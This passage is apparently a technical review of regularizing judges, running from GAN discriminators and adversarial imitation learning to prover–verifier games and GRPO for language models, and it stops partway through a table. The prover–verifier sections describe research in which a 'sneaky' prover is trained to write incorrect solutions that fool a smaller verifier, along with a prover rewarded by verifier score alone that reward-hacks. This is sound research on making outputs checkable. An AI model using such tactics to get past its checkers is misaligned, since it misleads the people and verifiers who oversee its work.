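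Limiting the heads did not stop long training runs from deteriorating. The heads receive the vision model's features through a random mixing, which earlier methods draw once and keep. After training with one mixing, the average gap between real and generated scores was about 5, but it fell to about 0 when Li and colleagues substituted a new random mixing. The discriminator's scoring had become specific to the mixing used in training. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps while continuing to train the same networks prevented the late deterioration.

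## 2016 to 2026: imitation learning, where the discriminator's score is a reward

Image generators learn through the discriminator's input gradient. In adversarial imitation learning, which mostly trains simulated robots to copy an expert, the learner usually receives only the discriminator's score, much as a prover receives only its verifier's score. Researchers have tested gradient penalties and spectral normalization in this setting for years, and their results show when limiting the discriminator helps a learner that does not receive its gradient.

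### Generative adversarial imitation learning

A robot's policy observes a state $s$, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, and chooses an action $a$, such as the forces to apply. The simplest way to copy an expert is to train the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But small errors take the robot into states that the expert never visited, where the policy was not trained and makes larger errors.

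Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted the GAN to this problem. Their method, GAIL, repeats four steps:

1. Let the policy control the robot, and record the states and actions.
2. Train a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the expert.
3. Give each of the policy's actions the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to increase its total reward.

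An action with $D=0.1$ earns a reward of 0.11, and one with $D=0.9$ earns 2.30. For step 4, *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) gives a policy gradient that weights each action by its value $Q(s,a)$. This is the expected total of the current and all later rewards, where a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. GAIL used TRPO, a form of policy gradient that limits how much each update changes the policy. According to the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), TRPO makes the policy less sensitive to noise in the gradient.

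GAIL is on-policy, meaning that each update uses only the current policy's behavior. Later, off-policy versions reuse stored behavior from earlier policies, which can cut the practice a robot needs by up to a factor of 100. They also train a value network to predict $Q$, using the current reward plus $\gamma$ times the network's own prediction for the next step as the target (bootstrapping). The policy then follows the gradient of the value network with respect to the action. The policy does therefore learn from an input gradient, but it is the gradient of a value network trained on the discriminator's scores, not of the discriminator itself.

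### Training with and without a gradient penalty

In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis suspected that discriminators overfit to the expert's data and produce narrow peaks of reward there. The value network would then learn the same peaks, and the policy would overfit to them.

Blondé and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots. The simplest, a double pendulum, has a state of 11 numbers and an action of one number, while the humanoid has a state of 376 numbers and an action of 17. Each policy learned from up to ten expert demonstrations, reduced to about 50 steps each. They measured success by the task's true reward, which the policy did not receive in training, so a discriminator that gave higher scores could not inflate the results. They used the WGAN-GP penalty with $\lambda=10$, applied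 to the discriminator's probability.

Without the gradient penalty, the off-policy method learned almost nothing. Spectral normalization alone helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the policies were still far worse than the expert. With the gradient penalty, the policies came close to the expert's performance. The penalty made a large difference on every robot except the pendulum.

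On-policy GAIL did not need the penalty to reach its best performance. The penalty made learning faster on some robots, including the humanoid, and slower on others. A learner that receives only scores therefore does not always need a limited judge. Blondé and colleagues attribute the off-policy version's need for the penalty to bootstrapping, which passes on isolated peaks in the reward, whereas adding up actual rewards over a long run averages them out. The two versions also differ in other ways, such as the reuse of old behavior.

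Blondé and colleagues also tried training the policy with the discriminator's gradient, but only when it agreed with the value network's. The two gradients almost always disagreed slightly, so the policy rarely used the discriminator's and did no better. The discriminator's gradient favors actions that look expert-like now, even if they lead to worse states later.

### Where to apply the penalty

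The next experiments compared penalties applied at different points. Blondé and colleagues checked whether the discriminator's slope exceeded the target of 1 by calculating $\exp(-\max(0,\|\nabla D\|-1)^2)$ at the states and actions of the trained policy. This measure is 1 if the slope is at most 1, and 0.37 if the slope is 2.

| Where the penalty applies | Measure of compliance | Performance |
|---|---|---|
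| Random blends of expert and learner data (WGAN-GP) | Close to 1 | Best on all but the easiest robot |
| Expert data plus noise | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the robot | Lower and less stable |
| Learner data plus noise | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the robot | Lower and less stable |
| Nowhere | Near 0 | Very poor |

Blondé and colleagues suggest that blends work best because they lie between the learner's behavior and the expert's. Smoothing the score there gives the policy gradually rising rewards to follow. But the noise had a variance of 10, while the states were limited to values between −5 and 5, so it spread the penalty over a very wide area. Less noise might have narrowed the gap.

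They also varied the penalty's strength from 0.001 to 10. Stronger penalties kept the slope below 1 more often, and staying below 1 more often went with better imitation. This correlation fits their explanation but does not prove it, since changing the penalty can affect more than the slope.

A target slope of zero worked poorly unless the penalty was very weak, even though zero-centered penalties are the ones with local convergence proofs for GANs. One likely reason is that a flatter discriminator rewards different actions more similarly, so the policy has less to learn from. As with image GANs, a one-sided penalty performed about as well as the two-sided one.

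### From a smooth reward to a smooth value function

Blondé and colleagues argued that a Lipschitz reward makes the value function Lipschitz too, which should make training more stable for both the value network and the policy. Their proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, so taking action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the state $f(s,a)$, and that the policy always chooses the action $\mu(s)$ in state $s$. It also assumes that $f$, $\mu$ and the reward are differentiable, and that the reward is $\delta$-Lipschitz everywhere.

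Let $A$ and $B$ be upper limits on the derivatives of $f$ and $\mu$. If the current state and action change by a small distance $\varepsilon$, the next state changes by at most $A\varepsilon$ and the next action by at most $AB\varepsilon$. Together, they change by at most $q\varepsilon$, where $q=A\sqrt{1+B^2}$. After $k$ steps the change is at most $q^k\varepsilon$, so the reward at that step changes by at most $\delta q^k\varepsilon$. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

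$$\|\nabla Q\|\le\delta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\gamma q)^k=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma q}\qquad\text{if }\gamma q<1$$

The paper's own bound, $\delta/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2A^2\max(1,B^2)}$, is too small. If a robot never moves, its policy is constant, its reward equals its state, and $\gamma=0.9$, then its value is ten times its state. The slope of the value is therefore 10, but the formula limits it to 2.3. The proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of gradients is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the gradients point the same way. The corrected bound gives exactly 10.

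The condition $\gamma q<1$ is hard to meet. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $B=1$, $A$ must be below 0.71, so the physics must shrink any small change by at least 29% at every step. If $\gamma q$ is 1.1, the bound over a 1,000-step episode is more than $10^{42}\delta$, which is useless. The theorem also applies to the true value function, not the network's estimate of it. It explains how a smooth reward could help, but it doesn't guarantee stable training on these robots.

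Another complication is that the penalty limits the slope of $D$, not of the reward. If the reward is $-\log(1-D)$, its slope is the slope of $D$ divided by $1-D$, which makes little difference early in training, when the learner's scores are near 0. If the reward is $\log D$, the slope is divided by $D$, so at $D=0.001$ the reward is 1,000 times as steep as the discriminator. Blondé and colleagues offer this as the reason $\log D$ performed poorly in their tests.

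Smoothing the value network directly was not enough. All the main off-policy runs added noise to the actions used in the value network's targets, which works much like a gradient penalty with respect to the action, but they still failed without a penalty on the discriminator. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) similarly reports that spectral normalization seemed to improve training when applied to the discriminator but made no noticeable difference on the value network, though the test was not rigorous.

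### A comparison of seven regularizers

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested whether the penalty is necessary. They trained more than 500,000 policies on ten tasks, randomly varying dozens of settings, including seven ways to regularize the discriminator. Five tasks used walking or running robots, and the other five used a robotic hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. For two of the hand tasks, the demonstrations came from people instead of trained policies.

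Spectral normalization performed best overall. Gradient penalties performed slightly worse, matching dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques not designed for adversarial training. The ranking stayed the same when each regularizer had its best settings.

On the four easiest tasks, regularization helped little or not at all, and policies trained without it did very well. Blondé and colleagues had found the gradient penalty essential on the same four robots. Tuning probably explains much of the disagreement. Orsini and colleagues found that an unregularized discriminator worked best with a learning rate of 0.000001, at least 100 times lower than the policy's, while a discriminator with a gradient penalty or spectral normalization was much less sensitive to its learning rate. Limiting the discriminator was therefore unnecessary on these tasks, but it made good settings easier to find.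 It mattered more on the humanoid and the robotic hand.

In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also encourage a smaller Lipschitz constant, though less directly. This may explain why those methods matched the gradient penalty. It less easily explains the success of unregularized discriminators trained with a low learning rate, which does not limit the slope.

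The comparison also weakens their explanation for the failure of $\log D$. On tasks with demonstrations from trained policies, $\log D$ did only marginally worse than the best reward function once the discriminator could see when an episode had ended. Without that information, the sign of the reward matters. Because $\log D$ is always negative, a robot can get a higher total reward by falling over and ending the episode early, whereas $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive and rewards it for staying upright.

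Regularization helped more with human demonstrations, which suggests that discriminators overfit more easily to people's idiosyncrasies. On the two tasks with human data, however, a loss that treats the learner's behavior as unlabeled instead of wrong worked better than gradient penalties or spectral normalization, and was the best method overall. A target slope of 1 was slightly better than 0 on most tasks, but 0 was much better for hammering with human demonstrations.

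### A distance that reflects the environment

The choice of distance matters for robots as it does for images. Two points on opposite sides of a maze wall are close in Euclidean distance, so a 1-Lipschitz discriminator must score them similarly, even if the route between them is long. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) learned a better distance before training the discriminator.

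They first collected 10,000 pairs of successive states from random behavior, about 1% of the data used later for imitation. They used these pairs to train a network to predict which states a robot would visit on its way from a given state to various goals. Part of this network, $\phi$, turns a state into a vector, and the Euclidean distance between vectors reflects how the robot can move between states. They then froze $\phi$ and used the WGAN-GP penalty to train a Wasserstein critic on the vectors of successive states. A logistic function turned the critic's scores into rewards between 0 and 1.

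Each policy learned from a single expert demonstration that contained states but no actions. The table gives average returns on a standard scale (higher is better):

| Robot | Expert | With learned distance | With ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 113.2 | 108.8 | 108.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 88.4 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Walker2d | 106.8 | 106.5 | 62.4 |
| Ant | 117.0 | 90.5 | 40.7 |
| Average | 106.4 | 99.1 | 74.4 |

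The best competing method averaged 92.5, although several others did better on Ant. The learned distance was most useful in mazes when the robot started from an unfamiliar position. In a medium-sized maze with small random changes to the starting position, the method scored 143.4 with the learned distance and −17.0 without it.

The learned distance does not always help. When Yang and colleagues added it to WDAIL, an earlier Wasserstein method, the average return fell from 89.9 to 53.0. Strong noise in the robot's actions also halved the average return of their own method, and their theory assumes nearly deterministic physics. Both columns of the table use a gradient penalty, so comparing them shows the effect of the distance, not the penalty.

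### Spectral normalization without a gradient penalty

*Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2026) replaced the usual discriminator with two networks. One has random weights and stays frozen, and the other learns to predict its output. Training lowers the prediction error $h(x)$ on expert data and raises it on the learner's data. The reward is $e^{-h(x)}$, so an error of 0 gives a reward of 1 and an error of 2 gives 0.14.

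If $h$ is 1-Lipschitz, this training objective estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance between the expert's and learner's behavior. The method uses spectral normalization to keep $h$'s Lipschitz constant moderate, but does not hold it to exactly 1. Even if both networks and the function that compares their outputs are 1-Lipschitz, the constant is only guaranteed to be at most 2, because the two networks' outputs can move in opposite directions.

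Noise-Guided Transport matched the expert on a range of robots and outperformed the other methods overall, including an off-policy WGAN with a gradient penalty. It learned to control the humanoid from as few as 20 recorded steps, even without the expert's actions. Off-policy imitation therefore does not require a gradient penalty, even on a hard task. The method's success may owe more to its new reward model than to spectral normalization, which had failed with an ordinary discriminator in 2020. Both methods aim to estimate the Wasserstein distance, so the WGAN's weaker results suggest that the distance alone does not explain success, as Stanczuk and colleagues found for images.

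### From robot states to text

These experiments show that limiting a judge can help a learner that receives only the judge's scores. The benefit was greatest when a value network learned from those scores and passed its own gradient to the policy. A language model trained by policy gradient gets no such gradient with respect to its tokens, so in that respect it is closer to on-policy GAIL, where the penalty was optional.

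The penalty also relies on properties of robot states that text lacks. Blending two sets of joint angles gives another valid set, but blending two written solutions does not give a written solution, so discriminators of language-model output need other points at which to apply a penalty. A small change in joint angles also usually alters the robot's motion only slightly, whereas changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, and an accurate verifier must change its score sharply when that happens. A learned distance could allow this by placing the two solutions far apart, but it would have to reflect the logic of the solution. Yang and colleagues learn their distance from a robot's random movements, and random text would provide little information about which solutions are correct.

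## 2021 to 2026: how prover–verifier games restrain the verifier

Prover–verifier games come from interactive proofs in complexity theory, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover before accepting a claim. The verifier in an interactive proof is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas in machine learning it is usually a network that has to learn how to check. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), researchers have mainly used these games to train models whose outputs are easier for a weaker verifier to check. They have restrained the verifier in several ways, but not by limiting its slope.

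### Soundness, completeness and the order of play

A learned verifier makes mistakes, so practical versions of completeness and soundness allow some errors. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier wrongly reject a true claim with probability up to $\epsilon_c$ and wrongly accept a false one with probability up to $\epsilon_s$. The two error rates must add up to less than 1, which rules out guessing. For example, a verifier that accepts 70% of all claims at random has $\epsilon_c=0.3$ and $\epsilon_s=0.7$, for a total of 1.

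In the 2021 game, the verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Anil and colleagues compared eight versions, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem:

| Who commits first | When the players see the problem | Equilibria |
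|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier commits | Exactly the sound and complete strategies |
| Neither | After both commit | The sound and complete strategies, but also others in which the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover | After both commit | The prover can do best by revealing nothing |
| Any order | Before the verifier commits | The verifier just gives the known answer and checks nothing |

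A verifier that commits to its rule first has to account for the prover's best reply. If the rule accepts some false proof, the prover will use that proof, so only a sound and complete rule brings the verifier's loss to zero.

A small example shows why the prover shouldn't go first. The prover receives a bit, 0 or 1, and is trained to make the verifier answer 1. It can send the message "1" only if the bit is 1, the message "0" only if the bit is 0, and an ambiguous message at any time. If it commits to revealing the bit, the verifier assigns probability zero to the answer 1 whenever the bit is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If it always sends the ambiguous message, the verifier can only guess and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$, so the prover hides the bit.

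If both players learn at the same time, the prover takes the verifier's current rule as given. The message "1" is the most convincing, so the prover learns to send it whenever the bit is 1. The prover then sends ambiguous messages only when the bit is 0, and the verifier learns to reject them. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches this outcome if every allowed message starts with nonzero probability. The proof assumes the verifier learns much faster than the prover. It also adds label smoothing of strength $\lambda$ to the verifier's loss, so the verifier's final probability for a valid proof is $(1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$ instead of 1, or about 0.92 when $\lambda=0.1$.

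Hammond and Adam-Day showed that equilibria match sound, complete verifiers only under restrictions such as deterministic provers. Without these restrictions, a prover–verifier pair may be an equilibrium without being valid, or valid without being an equilibrium. They restored the match by letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds and by using each player's worst-case loss instead of its average loss, but their experiments did not train on the worst case.

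### Testing a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues trained networks on the bit problem, with 16 possible messages, and on a visual search task. In the search task, a 10-by-10 image contains one small plus sign, and the prover argues that it is blue. The verifier sees only part of the image, so it needs the prover's message to find the sign. In both tasks, the prover learned through the verifier's input gradient, as a GAN's generator learns through the discriminator's.

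A verifier could be accurate during training just because it has learned the patterns in its own prover's messages. To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. They also optimized the messages directly to raise the verifier's score. On the bit problem, the verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. On the images, it rejected 99% of false claims backed by directly optimized messages. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. BigGAN's frozen discriminator had been much easier to exploit, but the prover–verifier tasks are tiny and have a simple rule for checking a proof.

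The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training on the images, and the published figures come from the best point in the best of four runs. On the bit problem, giving the verifier five updates for each prover update made training more stable. The extra updates help stop the verifier from ignoring the prover's messages early on.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues used a prover–verifier game because training a language model only for correct answers made its solutions longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

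In their game, one language model plays two provers, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. Both prover and verifier come from the GPT-4 family, but the main verifier used only about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has four steps:

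1. Collect solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from each.
2. Train a verifier on these solutions, starting from the same initial weights and using the same amount of training in every round.
3. Freeze the verifier. Train the prover against it by reinforcement learning, also from its initial weights, on problems that the verifier has not seen.
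4. Stop when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and save the new solutions for the next round.

The verifier gives each solution $z$ to a problem $x$ an unbounded score $V(x,z)$. For a correct solution $z^+$ and an incorrect one $z^-$, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,z)^2\big]$$

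The first term has the same form as R3GAN's paired loss and depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 12 and 10 are as good as 1 and −1. The second term penalizes the size of the scores, so it favors 1 and −1 and keeps the scores centered on zero. It does not penalize how quickly scores change between similar solutions.

The prover's reward also depends on how each solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above it earns the difference if its correctness fits the prover's role, and loses that amount if it does not. For example, a helpful prover earns 0.8 for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, and −0.8 for an incorrect one with the same score.

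An alternative reward put correctness first and gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit its prover's role, but with this reward the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could identify the role without checking the mathematics. With this reward, a very small classifier could tell the provers apart throughout training. With the main reward, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last.

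### Accuracy and human checking

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and its solutions stayed readable, but it improved about half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

Seventy-five people tested the solutions' readability by judging each one within 45 seconds, making about 16,000 judgments in total. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved fewer problems. The verifier had never received human judgments of readability, so this is good evidence that solutions a small model can easily check can also be easy for people to check.

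The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People became worse at spotting the errors in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten participants. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their answers.

Verifiers from later rounds were harder to fool, even for newly trained sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding a prover only for its verifier score, which invites reward hacking. In each round, they trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds, and with some verifiers it had not done so after 8,000 training steps. But a small pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people could check the solutions.

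### The size of the verifier

The game worked similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

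Within the workable range, making the verifier smaller does not make it harder to fool. After the first round, none of the newly trained sneaky provers could fool verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Two of the three kinds of attack could still fool verifiers a tenth of that size until the fifth round.

Hammond and Adam-Day found a similar lower limit when their verifiers had to decide whether two graphs have the same structure. The smallest verifiers failed even with a prover's help. The prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the problem alone but strong enough to learn to question the prover. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a language model's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, because the model lacked the knowledge to challenge the prover.

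### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split the prover's work between two models. A solver is trained only to find correct answers, and its weights are then fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions to make them easier to check. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, while in its sneaky role it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

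This requires changing the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required the helpful prover to be correct on every problem. Kim and Lee required only that the verifier accept the faithful translator's solution whenever its answer is correct. They proved that if the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is sound and complete. The solver can still be wrong, in which case a sound verifier rejects the faithful translation.

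The experiments used grade-school mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter model as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The verifier trained on translations from all rounds so far, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before, so after four rounds the newest made up 8/15 (53%) of the mixture.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
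| Solver | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from an ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The design nearly guarantees this, since the translator only has to copy the answer to preserve accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit, because Kim and Lee's ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which they note may have lowered its accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues' game lost much less accuracy than Kim and Lee's ordinary game, reaching about 60% against 80% for training on correctness alone.

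It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not run a human study. They found that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. In one example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The faithful translation from the last round calculates 126 for the second day, then gives 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which is right.

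### What each restraint is for

A verifier that trains on its own successes can collapse into giving the same verdict every time. Hammond and Adam-Day saw this when they trained GPT-4o-mini to check programs for bugs, keeping only the transcripts in which the verifier had answered correctly. A verifier that rarely accepted anything at the start therefore saw few examples of correct acceptance and accepted even less. They greatly reduced the problem by replacing some of its verdicts with the true answers, less often as training went on. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a verifier trained alongside its generator ended up rejecting almost everything. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, prevented this.

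| Restraint | Used by | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller verifier | Kirchner and colleagues; Kim and Lee | A strong verifier may accept solutions that weaker readers cannot follow |
| Fixed amount of training per round | Kirchner and colleagues | Later verifiers might otherwise be harder to fool only because they trained longer |
| Solutions from earlier provers | Kirchner and colleagues; Hammond and Adam-Day; Kim and Lee | A prover could reuse tricks that worked in earlier rounds |
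| Equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions | Kirchner and colleagues; *CoVerRL* | The verifier could do well by favoring one verdict |
| Penalty on squared scores | Kirchner and colleagues; Kim and Lee | Scores can drift or become very large |
| Label smoothing | Anil and colleagues | Extreme probabilities can make training degenerate |

Kirchner and colleagues do not explain why they fixed the amount of verifier training, so the reason in the table is an inference. They also did not remove the restraints one at a time, so it is unclear how much each restraint other than size contributed to their results.

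### No limit on the slope

Anil and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues, and Kim and Lee trained their verifiers without a gradient penalty, spectral normalization or any other limit on how steeply the verifier's output can change with its input. The last two groups penalized provers for moving too far from their initial behavior, but this penalty doesn't constrain the verifier.

These groups attributed unstable training to the verifier's size, unbalanced data, differences in style between provers, and weight sharing between the helpful and sneaky roles. None of them blamed a steep verifier, but they did not measure its slope, so their experiments cannot rule out steepness as a cause. Anil and colleagues suspected that advances in GAN training could help, but left this to future work.

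*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) comes closest in this literature to a slope limit, but it limits how a conclusion depends on the evidence rather than how a network's score depends on the text. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and a second model estimates how likely each is to be true. Small changes in these probabilities must change the verdict only slightly. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the verdict follows the majority. Reversing any 99 studies leaves the verdict unchanged, since at least 301 would still be in favor. The probability of a different verdict is at most about four times the largest change in the probability of any single study's result, which is a Lipschitz condition with a constant of about 4. A mathematical proof usually fails the condition, because one false step can overturn the conclusion.

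## Which arguments for limiting a discriminator apply to a verifier

The case for limiting a verifier's slope depends on which reasons for limiting a discriminator still hold when the input is text and the prover receives only scores. Policy gradient theory rarely mentions slope limits, so most conclusions drawn from it about them are inferences.

Many verifiers have no weights to normalize or gradient to penalize, because they are programs rather than neural networks. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes programs that compare a final answer with a reference and programs that run the solution, for instance by testing code. It also describes language models that judge the solution, and these have both weights and a gradient.

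### Flat scores and vanishing gradients

A perfect discriminator gives a generator no gradient, but a verifier that is just as flat around every solution can still train a prover, because a policy gradient depends only on differences between scores. Learning stalls when those differences are small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured them with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs. Let $T$ be the training time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by a given amount. They proved that

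$$T\ \ge\ C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for output $y$ to prompt $x$, and the variance is that of the initial model's outputs. The constant $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the maximum length of the outputs, the penalty for moving away from the initial model, and how strongly the network responds to its weights. The bound holds whether one measures the rise by the judge's score or by the true reward, and it does not depend on the judge's accuracy. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the policy gradient small. Razin and colleagues added that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

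If a verifier scores solutions 1 or 0, the variance of the scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of solutions that pass. The variance is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. If every prompt had a pass rate of 1% instead of 50%, the minimum training time would be about 2.9 times as long. The variance is low only because the prover so rarely succeeds, so a better verifier would not help.

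Sampling makes this worse. Many training methods sample a group of $G$ solutions to each problem and compare their scores, so a group with identical scores provides no training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate. For groups of eight, the probability is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50% and 92% at a pass rate of 1%. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of such groups would have identical scores.

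Razin and colleagues also tested their theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used a high-quality reward model as the true reward and trained five others to imitate it, each on a different mixture of data. A sixth ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores. On a common scale, its scores had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. The language model improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model, even though the other five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of its initial answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own answers. These correlations are rough, since they come from only a few reward models. Accuracy matters more in longer training, where the true reward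 levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may fall.

A tight slope limit could therefore slow learning. If all the sampled solutions lie within a distance $d$ of each other, the scores of a $K$-Lipschitz verifier differ by at most $Kd$, so their variance is at most $(Kd)^2/4$. With $K=1$ and $d=0.1$, this bound is 0.0025, a hundredth of the variance of pass/fail scores at a 50% pass rate.

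When all eight solutions are wrong, a verifier with graded scores might help by scoring the one closest to correct highest. But a slope limit doesn't produce useful grades, since a verifier that scores all eight 0 also satisfies it.

### Group normalization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard way to train language models to reason, uses a group's scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ to calculate an advantage for each solution:

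$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The update makes solutions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The scores (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (1, 2, 3) both give advantages of about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so a limit that only divides every score by ten doesn't change the advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the scores. GRPO also has no value network, the component through which sharp rewards seem to have harmed off-policy imitation learning.

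Some methods, including Dr. GRPO and RLOO, don't divide by $\sigma$. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one solution in a group of eight is correct, omitting this division makes the advantages nearly three times smaller. With these methods, dividing the scores by ten does make the policy gradient ten times smaller, but a lower learning rate would also shrink the updates. If training also penalizes the prover for moving away from its initial behavior, smaller scores make that penalty relatively stronger.

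Shrinking the scores can matter even with normalization if a logistic function then turns them into probabilities. For example, raw scores of 2, 4 and 8 for three solutions become probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997, which give advantages of −1.40, 0.53 and 0.87. Dividing the raw scores by ten first gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.69 and advantages of −1.08, −0.24 and 1.33. Training then discourages the middle solution instead of encouraging it, and favors the best one more strongly. This resembles Rosca's finding that spectral normalization helps a discriminator partly by keeping its probabilities away from 0 and 1. This GAN argument probably applies most directly to a verifier, but a prover that receives raw scores gets the same benefit without any limit on the verifier.

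Dividing by $\sigma$ can itself make training smoother. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound, for each problem, on how quickly the policy gradient changes as the model's weights change. The bound is proportional to the reward variance, so the gradient changes slowly on problems the model nearly always or almost never solves. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes the steps on those problems relatively larger.

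GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores, has a better proven convergence bound than the same method without the division if the average standard deviation is below 0.4. This condition fails if the model solves half of its attempts on every problem. The proof also assumes that each problem has one correct answer and that learning one problem doesn't affect the others. In the accompanying experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the difference was not statistically significant. The Lipschitz constant in this theory limits how fast the policy gradient changes with the prover's weights, so controlling it doesn't require limiting the verifier.

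### The distance between two proofs

If a valid proof and a copy with one wrong sign are 0.1 apart, a 1-Lipschitz verifier's scores for them differ by at most 0.1. When the valid proof scores 0.95, the copy therefore scores at least 0.85. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would require a Lipschitz constant of at least 9.

A gap of 0.1 is enough if the group contains only these two proofs, because normalization enlarges it. It is less useful in a mixed group. The table adds two unrelated wrong proofs and compares an exact verifier with a limited one:

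| Solution | Exact score | Advantage | Limited score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 1 | 1.73 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Copy with one wrong sign | 0 | −0.58 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
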